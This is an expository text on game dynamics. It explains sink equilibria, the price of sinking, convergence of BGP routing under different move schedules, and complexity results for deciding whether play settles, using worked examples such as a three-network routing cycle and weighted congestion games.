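Moving simultaneously is a mild form of delay, since players don't see each other's latest choices. This delay is enough to keep play from settling in the example. If all three players start on 0 and always move together, they end up alternating between (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

With more players and more strategies, a game can settle under every schedule without being dominance-solvable, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given game settles under every schedule.

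### What worst-case schedules mean for real networks

The schedules in these proofs are fair only in a weak sense. A fair schedule may leave a player idle for any finite time, and the proofs choose who moves next in order to prevent settling. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2009) examines what happens when idleness is limited. In one example, each of n players chooses x if all the others are on x, and y otherwise. The two stable states are all x and all y. Play can avoid both only if exactly one player is on y at any time, and that player and the next one always move together, which passes the y along. Each player then has to sit out n − 2 steps in a row, so play always settles if every player moves at least once in every n − 2 steps. In other systems the paper constructs, an oscillation requires some player to be idle for a time that grows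 exponentially with the number of players.

Limiting how long a network can stay idle also makes it possible to bound how long BGP takes to settle. Sami and colleagues define a phase as a period in which every network hears from all its neighbours and then chooses a route at least once. If there is no dispute wheel, BGP settles within about as many phases as there are networks. It can take that long even under the Gao-Rexford conditions. In their example, the networks form a line, and each prefers to reach the destination through the one before it, provided that one goes there directly. When the first network comes online, the change passes along the line one network per phase.

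That bound is of little use for an internet of 80,000 networks. But under the Gao-Rexford conditions, BGP also settles within 2α + 2 phases, where α is the length of the longest chain of customers and providers. Sami and colleagues put α at around 5, which gives 12 phases. The length of each phase depends on its slowest network, so the limit doesn't translate directly into seconds.

Without such conditions, a worst-case theorem shows that oscillation is possible but not how likely it is. Fabrikant and colleagues argue that settling with probability 1 is the realistic notion of convergence for most distributed systems. The internet's record gives this some support. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2012), in *Network-Destabilizing Attacks*, point out that the conditions for avoiding oscillation are delicate, yet the internet appears stable despite frequent configuration errors and attacks. The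 wedgies that Griffin and Huston described could all oscillate in theory, but the problem they reported was that routes got stuck in the wrong state.

However, play settles with probability 1 only if the timing is random enough and networks respond to current information. Routers that run similar software over links with steady delays may not meet either condition. In the cloud provider's network that Gu and colleagues studied, the two switches' routes kept flapping, though they would have settled if the switches had taken turns.

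## Sink equilibria: definition, existence and limits

In the three-network routing example, play never settles, whatever the order of moves, but it always ends up cycling through the same six profiles. In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) proposed treating such a set of profiles as an outcome of the game, just like a profile where play stops.

### Definition and existence

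A sink equilibrium is a strongly connected component of the state graph with no arcs leading out of it. Players can get from any profile in the component to any other, and no permitted switch takes them outside it. The four profiles of matching pennies form a sink equilibrium. Ties aside, a pure Nash equilibrium is a sink with only one profile, called a singleton sink.

Some finite games have no pure Nash equilibrium, but every finite game has a sink equilibrium. The proof is short:

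1. Shrink each strongly connected component of the state graph to a dot, and keep the arcs between components.
2. The resulting picture has no loops, as the first section showed.
3. Start at any dot and follow the arcs. Without loops, the walk never visits a dot twice. There are finitely many dots, so the walk must come to one with no arc out.
4. That dot is a component that no switch leaves, which makes it a sink equilibrium.

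The proof works for any payoffs, but only if the game is finite. If a player can name any whole number and prefers higher ones, every profile leads to another with a higher number, so there is no sink.

### Where random play ends up

Suppose that at each step one player is picked uniformly at random and switches to a best response, or stays put if it is already playing one. The walk in the proof can start anywhere, so every profile has a path to a sink. By the argument for weakly acyclic games, play therefore enters a sink with probability 1. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, describe the profiles in sinks as those that random play still has a chance of visiting after a very long time.

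Once play is inside a sink, the fraction of time it spends at each profile approaches a fixed number. At these long-run proportions, play arrives at each profile as often as it leaves. Since every profile in the sink can be reached from every other, only one set of proportions meets this condition, so the proportions don't depend on where play entered the sink. Goemans and colleagues use them to calculate a sink's average social value, which is the basis of their price of sinking.

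### Eight profiles for three networks

In the three-network example, each network either goes direct (D) or forwards through its neighbour (V, for "via"). Network 1's neighbour is 3, 3's is 2, and 2's is 1. A network prefers V if its neighbour is going direct, and D otherwise. Writing VDD for the profile in which 1 forwards and the other two go direct, the whole state graph is as follows:

| Profile | Networks that want to switch | Next profile |
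|---|---|---|
| DDD | 1, 2 and 3 | VDD, DVD or DDV |
| VVV | 1, 2 and 3 | DVV, VDV or VVD |
| VDD | 3 | VDV |
| VDV | 1 | DDV |
| DDV | 2 | DVV |
| DVV | 3 | DVD |
| DVD | 1 | VVD |
| VVD | 2 | VDD |

Play leaves DDD and VVV at the first switch, and the other six profiles form a cycle that is the only sink equilibrium. At each profile in the cycle, exactly one network would gain by switching, and that network is picked with probability one third at each step. Play therefore stays equally long at each profile on average, so each accounts for one sixth of the time in the long run.

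With these proportions, network 1 has its favourite route a third of the time, at VDD and VVD. It goes direct half of the time, at DDV, DVV and DVD. For the remaining sixth, at VDV, it forwards to a neighbour that has stopped going direct, so its chosen route no longer exists. By symmetry, the same fractions hold for networks 2 and 3.

### A cycle with an exit

The routing game by Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira from the previous section has the same eight profiles, and its cycle runs through the same six in the opposite direction.

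This cycle isn't a sink, because play can leave it for the equilibrium, DDD, at three of the six profiles. DDD is therefore the only sink equilibrium, and the long-run proportion of time that play spends at each profile in the cycle is zero. Someone who watched either system go around its cycle a few times could not tell whether the cycle would last, because that depends on switches that networks could have made but did not.

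### Best responses or better responses

Goemans and colleagues defined sinks on the best-response graph. Later authors often use the preference graph, which has an arc for every improving move, and Biggar and Shames note that "sink equilibrium" is now used for both versions.

The two versions can give different sinks. In the three-by-three game from the first section, the best-response graph has two sinks, the equilibrium (a, x) and the cycle of four profiles, but the preference graph has only the equilibrium as a sink.

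A sink can also grow when players may make any improving move, not only a best response. Suppose that in matching pennies Row has a third strategy, sitting out, with which it loses half a point whatever Column does. Sitting out is better than losing a full point but worse than winning one, so it is never a best response, and the sink of the best-response graph is still the cycle of four profiles. In the preference graph, a losing Row can switch to sitting out and later start playing again, so all six profiles form one sink.

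In the long run, play in this larger sink spends more time at some profiles than at others. Suppose that a losing Row is equally likely to turn its coin over or sit out. Play then moves from (tails, heads) to (out, heads) with probability 1/4 at each step. It leaves (out, heads) whenever chance picks Row, which happens with probability 1/2. These flows balance only if play spends half as much time at (out, heads) as at (tails, heads). The balance conditions for the other profiles give one fifth of the time to each of the four ordinary profiles and one tenth to each of the two in which Row sits out.

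Every sink of the preference graph contains at least one sink of the best-response graph. No improvement leaves a preference sink, so no best response does either, and a walk along best responses that starts inside must end in a best-response sink inside. The best-response graph therefore has at least as many sinks as the preference graph. But a best-response sink may lie outside every sink of the preference graph, as the cycle in the three-by-three game does.

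### Ties

A tie arises when a player can switch strategies without changing their payoff. If the state graph leaves such switches out, every pure Nash equilibrium is a singleton sink. If it includes them, each tie becomes a pair of arcs in opposite directions, and the only singleton sinks are strict equilibria, where any switch would leave the player worse off. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, give two definitions of stability, one that counts a tie as a way out of a set and one that doesn't.

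Including or excluding tie arcs can completely change the prediction. In Milchtaich's two-stage game, the first player goes left or right, and the second player has a plan, generous or selfish, for each side, which gives eight profiles. Without tie arcs, the game has two singleton sinks, the profiles in which the second player is selfish on both sides.

With tie arcs, the second player can switch to a generous plan for the right while the first player is on the left, without lowering its own payoff. The first player then benefits by moving right, the second player changes its plan again, and play can go on to visit every profile, so all eight profiles form a single sink.

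Abbadi and colleagues point out that a small change in the payoffs removes most ties. Such a change doesn't help here if the payoffs depend only on the outcome. While the first player is on the left, the second player's two plans lead to the same outcome, so they must have the same payoff.

In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) include tie arcs but give each one a probability ε, and study what happens as ε shrinks to zero. They picture an indifferent player as drifting between its two strategies in tiny random steps, which takes far longer than an improving switch. In the two-stage game, some player can strictly improve at every profile except the two equilibria, so play leaves the other profiles quickly. As ε shrinks, play spends nearly all its time at the two equilibria, even though the sink contains eight profiles.

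Ties also matter before play reaches a sink. If play can leave a set of profiles only through ties, it stays there long enough for the share of time it spends at each profile to settle to a long-run value. Hakim and colleagues use these shares to work out which tie play will eventually leave by.

### Several sinks

A game with several sinks leaves open which one play will enter. Hakim and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let h(i) be the probability that play starting at profile i ends in a particular sink, and let p(i, j) be the probability that the next switch leads from i to j. Then h is 1 inside that sink, 0 inside the other sinks, and everywhere else

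h(i) = sum over j of p(i, j) · h(j).

Given a probability for each starting profile, the solution gives a probability for each sink.

Hakim and colleagues set p(i, j) in proportion to what the switching player gains. Suppose that in Coordination both players get 3 for matching heads, 1 for matching tails and 0 for a mismatch. From a mismatch, one player can gain 3 by switching to heads and the other can gain 1 by switching to tails. Play therefore ends at heads with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 if both players were equally likely to move. If all four starting profiles are equally likely, play ends at heads with probability 5/8 under the weighted rule and 1/2 under the equal one.

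### Sinks and mixed equilibria

Sink equilibria and mixed Nash equilibria both exist in every finite game, and both generalise the pure Nash equilibrium by allowing for chance. In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises independently with fixed probabilities. In a sink, the players' choices depend on one another, because each player responds to what the others are doing now. Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, use the name Markov-Conley chain for a randomised generalisation of the pure equilibrium that arises from game dynamics in this way.

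The two predictions can differ widely, as in the three-network example. Suppose each network values its favourite route at 2, the direct route at 1, and a vanished route at 0. In the only mixed equilibrium, every network goes direct with probability 1/2, so each of the eight profiles has probability 1/8. Under this equilibrium, play would be at DDD or VVV a quarter of the time, but networks that switch routes leave those two profiles and never return.

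The networks also do slightly better over the cycle than at the mixed equilibrium, as long as switching doesn't itself reduce their payoffs. At the equilibrium, each network gets 1 on average. Over the cycle, network 1 gets 2 at two profiles, 1 at three profiles and 0 at one, which averages 7/6.

This graph is well known in game theory. If we relabel the strategies, it is the graph of a three-player matching game by James Jordan. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows it beside the graph of a two-player game by Lloyd Shapley. In each game, the only sink is a cycle of six profiles, and in Jordan's game the payoffs on the cycle can be much better than at equilibrium.

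A version of Shapley's game is rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and a draw gives both players 0. Either player can improve on a draw by switching moves, and no improving switch leads to a draw, so the sink consists of the six profiles that are not draws. The mixed equilibrium gives each of the nine profiles probability 1/9, so under it the players draw one time in three.

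Biggar and Shames use a graph of this kind to answer the objection that a set of profiles is a vaguer prediction than an equilibrium. The sink excludes profiles that players would visit regularly under the mixed equilibrium, so here it is the more precise prediction.

### Sets closed under better or best replies

A sink can also be defined without components. Abbadi and colleagues call a set of profiles closed under better replies if no player can leave it by switching to a strategy that is at least as good for that player. The sinks of the preference graph, with tie arcs included, are exactly the closed sets that contain no smaller closed set. The profiles that play can reach from any profile in such a set form a closed set inside it, and so must make up the whole set. Every profile in the set therefore leads to every other, so the set is a sink.

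Economists have an older idea of closure, the CURB set (closed under rational behaviour), which Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 1991. A CURB set gives each player a set of allowed strategies that includes every best reply to any mixture of the other players' allowed strategies. CURB sets differ from sinks in two ways.

A CURB set restricts each player's strategies separately, so it must contain every combination of the allowed strategies, whereas a sink can leave some out. In the three-network example, the smallest CURB set allows both strategies for every network, so it contains all eight profiles, including DDD and VVV.

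CURB sets also include best replies to uncertain beliefs. In the version of matching pennies with a third strategy, suppose sitting out earns Row half a point instead of costing half a point. Sitting out is still never a best response to a coin Row can see, so the best-response sink excludes it. But it is the best reply if Row thinks heads and tails are about equally likely, so the smallest CURB set includes it. If sitting out costs half a point, it is never a best reply to any belief, so the smallest CURB set excludes it, although the sink of the preference graph includes it.

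Every CURB set contains a sink of the best-response graph, because it is closed under best responses to all beliefs, including pure profiles. CURB sets can be much larger than the sinks they contain. *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (2014) constructs games in which the best replies to each player's first two strategies bring in a third, adding the third brings in a fourth, and so on until the smallest CURB set is the entire game, though these games have an equilibrium that uses only a few strategies. Balkenborg and Hofbauer also use a looser notion, Voorneveld's prep sets (2004), which only need to contain one best reply to each belief.

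### Short-sighted players

Players in a best-response walk look only one move ahead. Goemans and colleagues concede that this assumption is "very restrictive and unrealistic in many situations", but reply that the definition does not depend on it. Arcs can stand for any switches that players might make, including simultaneous or planned ones, and the existence proof works for any finite graph. Griffin and colleagues' graph of NAUGHTY GADGET, for example, has arcs for simultaneous moves. But the modeler still has to decide which moves far-sighted players would make, because the concept of a sink does not specify them.

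In the three-network example, whether a far-sighted network would stop switching depends on payoffs that the state graph doesn't record. If network 3 stayed on its direct route, the others would settle and 3 would get 1 forever. With a favourite route worth 2, it averages 7/6 in the cycle, so it does better by continuing to switch. With a favourite route worth 1.25, it averages only about 0.92, so it would stop. The graph and sink are the same in both cases. The calculation also assumes no penalty for changing routes. Under the payoffs of Levin and colleagues, an unsettled route is worth 0, so stopping is always better.

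### The order of moves

The assumption that every player is equally likely to move next is also hard to defend for real networks, whose routers react at different speeds. The sinks depend only on which switches are possible, so they are the same under any random rule that gives every arc a positive probability. The long-run proportions, however, depend on the probabilities. If network 1 gets to reconsider half as often as each of the others, play stays twice as long at VDV and DVD, where only network 1 wants to switch. These two profiles then have proportions of one quarter each, and the other four have one eighth each.

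A more serious problem is that sink equilibria predict the result of random play, while play in a fixed order may never enter one. In the example by Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, the order 1, 3, 2 keeps play on the six-profile cycle forever, although the only sink is DDD.

Even random play can take a very long time to reach a sink. Goemans and colleagues show that some games have profiles that are exponentially many best responses away from any sink. In practice, players in such a game may never reach one.

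### When the sink is the whole game

In matching pennies, the sink contains every profile, so it rules nothing out. The same happens whenever a game's state graph is strongly connected, as the preference graph is in the version where Row can sit out.

The long-run proportions of time spent at each profile are still informative in these cases. In matching pennies, each profile occurs a quarter of the time, the same as at the mixed equilibrium. In the game with sitting out, Row sits out a fifth of the time, whereas it never does at the mixed equilibrium. But the proportions depend on who moves when and on how a player chooses among several improvements, so predicting them takes more assumptions than finding the sink.

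### Unit recall equilibria

Papadimitriou (2008), in *The Search for Equilibrium Concepts*, says an equilibrium concept should predict behaviour convincingly, exist in every game and be efficient to compute. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Mixed equilibria meet the existence requirement, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general.

Every finite game has a sink equilibrium, and Hakim and colleagues show how to find all of them in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table. But finding them is very hard in large games described in a more compact form.

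Fabrikant and Papadimitriou proved one of the first such hardness results and, in the same paper, proposed an alternative, the unit recall equilibrium. A player with unit recall remembers only the previous round and chooses the next move by applying a rule to it, such as best-response switching. A unit recall equilibrium is like a Nash equilibrium, except that the players choose rules instead of moves. Players who compare whole rules take account of what happens after the next move, which short-sighted players ignore.

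Unit recall equilibria do not exist in every game, but Fabrikant and Papadimitriou showed that a randomly drawn game has one with high probability. They also defined a weaker version, the componentwise unit recall equilibrium, which passes two of Papadimitriou's tests because it exists in every game and an efficient algorithm can find it. It is less clear that it passes his test of being convincing, since players would first have to arrive at suitable rules. Random switching, by contrast, leads players to a sink equilibrium from any starting point, and most later work on game dynamics has built on sink equilibria instead.

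## The price of sinking

Goemans and colleagues used sink equilibria to measure how much a group loses when its members each follow their own interests and play never settles. The measure requires a social value, a number that rates each profile for the group. The sum of the players' payoffs is a common choice, but an analyst can use any other.

### Two ratios

An older measure, now called the price of anarchy, assumes that play reaches an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed it in *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999). It is the best possible social value divided by the value of the worst Nash equilibrium. If the social value is a cost, the division goes the other way, so 1 is always the best possible result.

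Suppose two players each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. A link's delay equals its load, and the social cost is the longer of the two delays. The lowest possible cost is 1, when the players use different links. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks a link at random. They choose the same link half the time, so the average cost is 1.5. The price of anarchy is the ratio of this cost to the lowest possible cost, so it is also 1.5.

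The price of sinking uses the worst sink instead of the worst equilibrium. Let π(s) be the long-run proportion of time that play in a sink Q spends at profile s. Then

value(Q) = sum over s in Q of π(s) · value(s),

and the price of sinking is the best possible social value divided by the lowest value(Q) of any sink. In the two-link game, players who collide separate at the first move and stay apart, so the price of sinking is 1.

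In the three-network routing example, let the social value be the number of networks on a permitted route, which is at most 3. The value alternates between 3 and 2 around the six-profile cycle, as the number of networks forwarding through a neighbour alternates between one and two. It drops to 2 when two networks forward because one of them forwards to a network that has stopped going direct. Play spends half its time at each value, so the average is 2.5 and the price of sinking is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. This stays the same if some networks move more often than others, because each network is the next to move at one profile with value 3 and one with value 2. The mixed equilibrium has an average value of only 2.25, because all three networks sometimes forward in a circle, so the price of anarchy is 3 / 2.25 ≈ 1.33.

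A sink can contain profiles much worse than its average. Mirrokni (2005), in *Approximation Algorithms for Distributed and Selfish Agents*, mentions rating a sink by its worst profile instead, which would raise the price in this example to 1.5. He preferred the average because it is closely related to how quickly play reaches good outcomes. *Price Competition, Fluctuations, and Welfare Guarantees* (2014), which studies sellers whose prices never settle, treats sink equilibria as a weaker tool because they give guarantees only on average.

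### A good equilibrium that play never reaches

Goemans and colleagues constructed a game for n players in which every equilibrium is nearly optimal but actual play is poor. Each player can do nothing and get 0, or choose between two kinds of action:

- Act responsibly, which always pays 1.
- Act selfishly by picking a number from 1 to n. One of the selfish players wins 2, and the others get 0.

The winner comes from a list of the selfish players in a fixed order. Its position on the list depends on the remainder when the sum of the selfish players' numbers is divided by how many of them there are. A remainder of 0 makes the first player the winner, a remainder of 1 the second, and so on. The social value is the sum of the payoffs, which is the number of responsible players plus 2 if anyone is selfish. With ten players, the best possible value is 11, reached when nine are responsible and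 one is selfish.

A player who can see the others' choices can always win. Raising its number by one passes the prize to the next player on the list, so some number makes that player the winner. Winning is worth 2, so acting responsibly is never a best response. Each player therefore turns selfish on its turn and takes the prize from the previous winner, who later picks a new number to win it back. Once all ten have had a turn, everyone stays selfish forever, even if play started at the optimum. Every profile in the only sink is worth 2, so the price of sinking is 11 / 2 = 5.5.

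Nash equilibria are much better, because a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by acting responsibly. Each player's expected payoff is therefore at least 1 in any equilibrium, so the social value is at least 10 and the price of anarchy is at most 1.1.

The difference comes from what the players know. In a mixed equilibrium, a player knows the others' probabilities but not their actual numbers, so it can't work out which number would win. If there are k selfish players, each wins about one time in k and earns about 2/k on average, which is less than 1 when k is more than 2, so being selfish is worthwhile only when few players do it. If all ten players use the same mix, each is selfish only about one time in six.

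If the winner's prize is 1.1 instead of 2, the price of sinking rises to 10.1 / 1.1, or about 9.2, while the price of anarchy is at most 1.01. As the prize falls towards 1, the price of sinking tends to n. According to lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Algorithms and Economics of Networks* (2007), a large price of anarchy suggests a need for central regulation, but a small one is not evidence that uncoordinated players will do well.

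### Valid-utility games

The ten-player game is an example of a valid-utility game. Adrian Vetta introduced this class in 2002, and it includes games in which firms choose where to open facilities or which markets to serve. A player's strategy in such a game is a set of actions, and the game meets three conditions:

- Adding an action never lowers the social value, and it adds no more to a larger collection of actions than to a smaller one.
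- A player's payoff is at least the amount by which the social value would fall if that player withdrew.
- The payoffs add up to no more than the social value.

In the ten-player game, for instance, the first selfish player adds 2 to the social value and later ones add nothing.

Vetta proved that the price of anarchy in these games is at most 2 when, as here, extra actions never lower the social value. Goemans and colleagues proved that the price of sinking is at most n + 1, so their example is close to the worst possible. To prove the n + 1 bound, let M be the best possible social value and v the value of the current profile.

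1. If a player switched to its part in the best profile, it would earn at least what that part adds to the social value. Its best response pays at least as much.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the n separate additions total at least what all the parts would add together, which is at least M − v. The payoffs from the n possible best responses therefore total at least M − v.
3. A randomly chosen player expects at least (M − v)/n after its move. The social value is at least as large as the mover's payoff, so it also averages at least (M − v)/n after the move.
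4. In the long run, the average social value A is the same before and after a move. So A ≥ (M − A)/n, which gives A ≥ M/(n + 1).

The third step ignores everyone's payoff except the mover's. This loses little in the ten-player game, because the mover takes the whole prize and the other selfish players get nothing.

### Weighted congestion games

In the traffic example from the first section, all drivers add equally to congestion, and the game has a potential. In a weighted congestion game, players may send different amounts of traffic, but each player sends all of its traffic along a single route. A player's cost is its amount of traffic times the delay on its route. These games still have a potential if delays grow linearly with load, but with quadratic delays they may have no pure equilibrium. Goemans and colleagues give an example on a network with six links, where two players share a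 starting point and a destination. Player 1 sends one unit of traffic and player 2 sends two.

| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay at load x | x + 33 | 13x | 3x² | 6x² | x² + 44 | 47x |

There are four routes. One uses link 6 alone, and the others use links 3 and 5, links 3, 4 and 2, and links 1 and 2. The only sink is this cycle:

| Player 1's links | Player 2's links | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Next switch |
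|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 5 | 47 | 120 | player 1, to pay 46 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 3, 5 | 46 | 150 | player 2, to pay 148 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2 | 48 | 148 | player 1, to pay 47 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 47 | 122 | player 2, to pay 120 |

The total costs are 167, 196, 196 and 169, which average 182. No profile costs less than 167, so the price of sinking is 182/167, or about 1.09.

At the first switch, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 30. Goemans and colleagues proved that the price of sinking is at most O(2^(2d) d^(2d+3)) when delays are polynomials of degree at most d, however many players there are, so small gains cannot do unlimited harm to others in these games. For comparison, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein had shown that the price of anarchy is at most O(2^d d^(d+1)).

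### How a player's own cost limits the harm to others

The argument is simplest with linear delays. Suppose a player with r units of traffic joins a link that already carries f units and has delay ax + b at load x. The delay rises by ar, which adds arf to the other users' total cost. The player's own cost on that link is r(a(f + r) + b), which is larger. Leaving its old links can only lower the other players' costs. So a switch never raises the others' total cost by more than the player's own new cost. For polynomial delays of degree d, the increase is at most d times the player's new cost.

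The total cost therefore changes by at most twice the player's new cost, minus its old cost, so it cannot rise if the player at least halves its cost. The next step is to compare the current total cost T with the sum of the costs that each of the n players would have after its own best response.

- If the sum is at most T/4, many players can save a lot. A random best response then lowers the total by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(2n) on average.
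- If the sum is more than T/4, even the players' best responses are expensive. Each player could switch to its route in the cheapest profile, which costs M in total, and its best response is at least as good as that. Goemans and colleagues show that T is then at most 4√(TM) + 4M, so T is at most 23.32M.

Whenever the total is above 23.32M, random best responses lower it on average. Below that level, a move can multiply it by at most 1 + 1/n on average. Together, these facts imply that the long-run average is below 70M. With higher degrees, the same steps give the general bound with larger constants.

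### Good outcomes after a few random moves

With linear delays, play eventually stops at a pure equilibrium, which costs at most 2.618 times the minimum. The bound of 70 is much weaker, but it applies much sooner. If play starts at cost C, the expected cost after j random best responses is at most

C · (1 − 1/(2n))^j + 69.96M.

With 100 players and a starting cost of 1,000 times the minimum, the expected cost falls to 70M within about 2,000 moves, or 20 per player. By contrast, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that best-response paths to an equilibrium can be exponentially long, even when all players send the same amount of traffic.

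When the total cost is very high, some players can greatly reduce their own costs, and random selection soon picks them. Reaching an equilibrium takes longer because play must continue until no player can improve, even slightly.

Mirrokni proves a similar result for basic-utility games, which are valid-utility games where each player's payoff is exactly its contribution to the social value. From a profile worth v, a random best response leads to an expected value of at least (1 − 2/n)v + M/n. After j moves from any start, the expected value is therefore at least

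(M/2) · (1 − (1 − 2/n)^j).

With ten players, this is about 45 per cent of the best possible value after ten moves and 49 per cent after twenty.

A single round of moves in an unlucky order can be worse. Mirrokni gives an example with ten markets, where market j is worth slightly less than 10/j and players who serve the same market split its value equally. Player i can serve only one market, which must be market 1 or one of markets i to 10. The players start with no markets and move in order. Player 1 takes market 1. For player 2, half of market 1 is worth slightly more than the whole of market 2, and each later player faces a similar choice. All ten end up in market 1, for a total value of about 10, whereas one player in each market would give a total of about 29. This is not an equilibrium, so the players would improve on it in the next round.

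Since the order of moves matters, a price of sinking can also be defined for a particular order. *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (2025) defines it for rules that determine who moves next, using the worst sink that play under the rule may reach.

### Smoothness and regret

These bounds required a separate proof for each class of games. For the price of anarchy, there is a general method called smoothness. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every profile, with social value v, satisfies

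sum over players of (current payoff − payoff after switching alone to the best profile) ≤ μv − λM.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so the left side is at least zero and v is at least (λ/μ)M.

The same bound holds for players who never settle, as long as they have no regret. A player has regret if one fixed strategy would have earned more on average against the moves the others made. If no player has regret, the time average of the left side is at least zero, so the average social value is at least (λ/μ)M.

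However, players who always make best responses can have regret. In the ten-player game, the selfish players earn 0.2 each on average, but any one of them would have earned 1 by acting responsibly throughout. The networks in the three-network cycle have no regret. With the earlier payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, each network averages 7/6, but would have earned only 1 from either fixed choice.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that a sink has any social value. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) shows that for any μ > λ ≥ 0 there is a (λ, μ)-smooth game whose only sink has a social value of zero. In the example, one of two players gains slightly by leaving the socially best profile, and the two then play a version of matching pennies in which every profile is worth zero.

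Konda and colleagues do find a guarantee for players who nearly share a goal. Suppose n radios each choose one of two channels, and the social value is the total interference they avoid by being on different channels. Each radio tries to maximise this total but has only estimates of how strongly each pair interferes. If every estimate lies between α times and 1/α times the true figure, the price of sinking is at most 3α² + (1 − α²)n. If the estimates are exact (α = 1), the bound is 3. With α = 0.95, it is about 3.7 for ten radios and 12.5 for a hundred. They consider the bound conservative, because the proof assumes the worst possible error at every profile.

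The guarantee is different when players accept any improvement, not only the best one. In a (λ, μ)-smooth game, every sink of this kind of play contains at least one profile worth (λ/μ)M or more. Play can reach such a profile from anywhere in the sink if players switch, one at a time, to their strategies in the best profile whenever this doesn't lower their payoffs. Each player switches at most once, and when every remaining player would lose by switching, the argument for Nash equilibria applies. In the ten-player game, the losing selfish players can improve from 0 to 1 by turning responsible, which eventually leads to the optimum of 11. But the same sink also contains the all-selfish profiles worth 2, so one good profile doesn't determine the average.

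Regret bounds are also limited because regret may take a long time to disappear. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) studies routing with so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic, where delays are polynomials of degree p. The price of anarchy in this setting grows only in proportion to p/ln p. Earlier work had also shown that the average flow approaches an equilibrium if drivers learn without regret. But with commonly used learning rates, play can spend a very long time in a pattern whose average cost approaches 2^p times the minimum as the load grows.

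Two identical roads with delay x^p show how such a ratio can arise. If all drivers take one road one day and the other the next, the delay is always 1, whereas an even split would give (1/2)^p. Each road carries half the traffic on average, which is the equilibrium flow, but no driver ever drives on a half-full road. For p = 4, the average delay is 16 times the minimum, compared with about 2.15 times for the worst equilibrium on any network.

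## How hard it is to tell whether play will settle

A program can list the eight profiles of the three-network example and follow the arcs to decide whether play settles. Whether a program can answer an operator's question about thousands of networks depends on exactly what the operator asks and on how the game is described.

### Kinds of difficulty

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the time or memory a problem requires grows with the length of its description. The results in this section use these terms:

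- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square of the description's length.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a program can try every short proof in turn and reuse the same memory.
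- **PLS** contains searches for a solution that no small change can improve. Such a solution always exists, but improving step by step may take exponentially long to reach one.
- A problem is **undecidable** if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and PLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, and that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still.

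The difficulty depends as much on how the game is described as on which question is asked about it. Writing out every payoff of a game with 30 players and two strategies each takes about 32 billion numbers. A congestion game of that size can be described by just a list of routes and a delay formula for each road. A game is succinct if its description is far smaller than its state graph, as it is for this congestion game.

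| Question | Kind of game | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stable state exist? | stable paths problem | NP-complete |
| Can BGP oscillate forever? | path preferences, with next hops as strategies | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this profile in a sink? | several succinct classes | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there a sink with more than one profile? | several succinct classes | PSPACE-complete |
| Does play settle under every fair schedule? | players see all moves at once | PSPACE-complete |
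| Does play settle under every fair schedule? | messages take time to arrive | undecidable |
| What are the sinks? | every payoff written out | near-linear time |

### Does a stable state exist?

A program can quickly check whether a proposed assignment of routes gives every network its best available path, so deciding whether a stable assignment exists is in NP. To show that this problem is also NP-hard, Griffin and colleagues turned a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a routing problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

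Their construction uses two of the gadgets as parts:

1. For each variable x, create a copy of DISAGREE with networks X and X′. In a stable assignment exactly one of them goes direct. If it is X, the variable is true, and if it is X′, the variable is false.
2. For each clause, create a network C whose only permitted paths run through a network that stands for one of the clause's three terms and then go direct to the destination. For "x or y or not z", these are C-X-0, C-Y-0 and C-Z′-0. C has a route exactly when at least one term is true.
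3. Connect a copy of BAD GADGET to each clause network, so that the copy can be stable only if C has a route.

The three-network version of BAD GADGET shows how the third step can work. Network 1 ranks a path through C above its other paths. If C has a route, network 1 takes the path through C and keeps it, network 2 stays on 2-0, and network 3 gets 3-2-0. If C has no route, the three networks have only their usual paths, and no assignment is stable. The whole system therefore has a stable assignment exactly when some choice of values makes every clause true.

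A formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses becomes a system of 361 networks, including the destination. Each extra variable adds two networks but doubles the number of combinations of values. An efficient test for stable assignments would also be an efficient way to tell whether any combination satisfies the formula, and nobody knows of one for 3-SAT in general.

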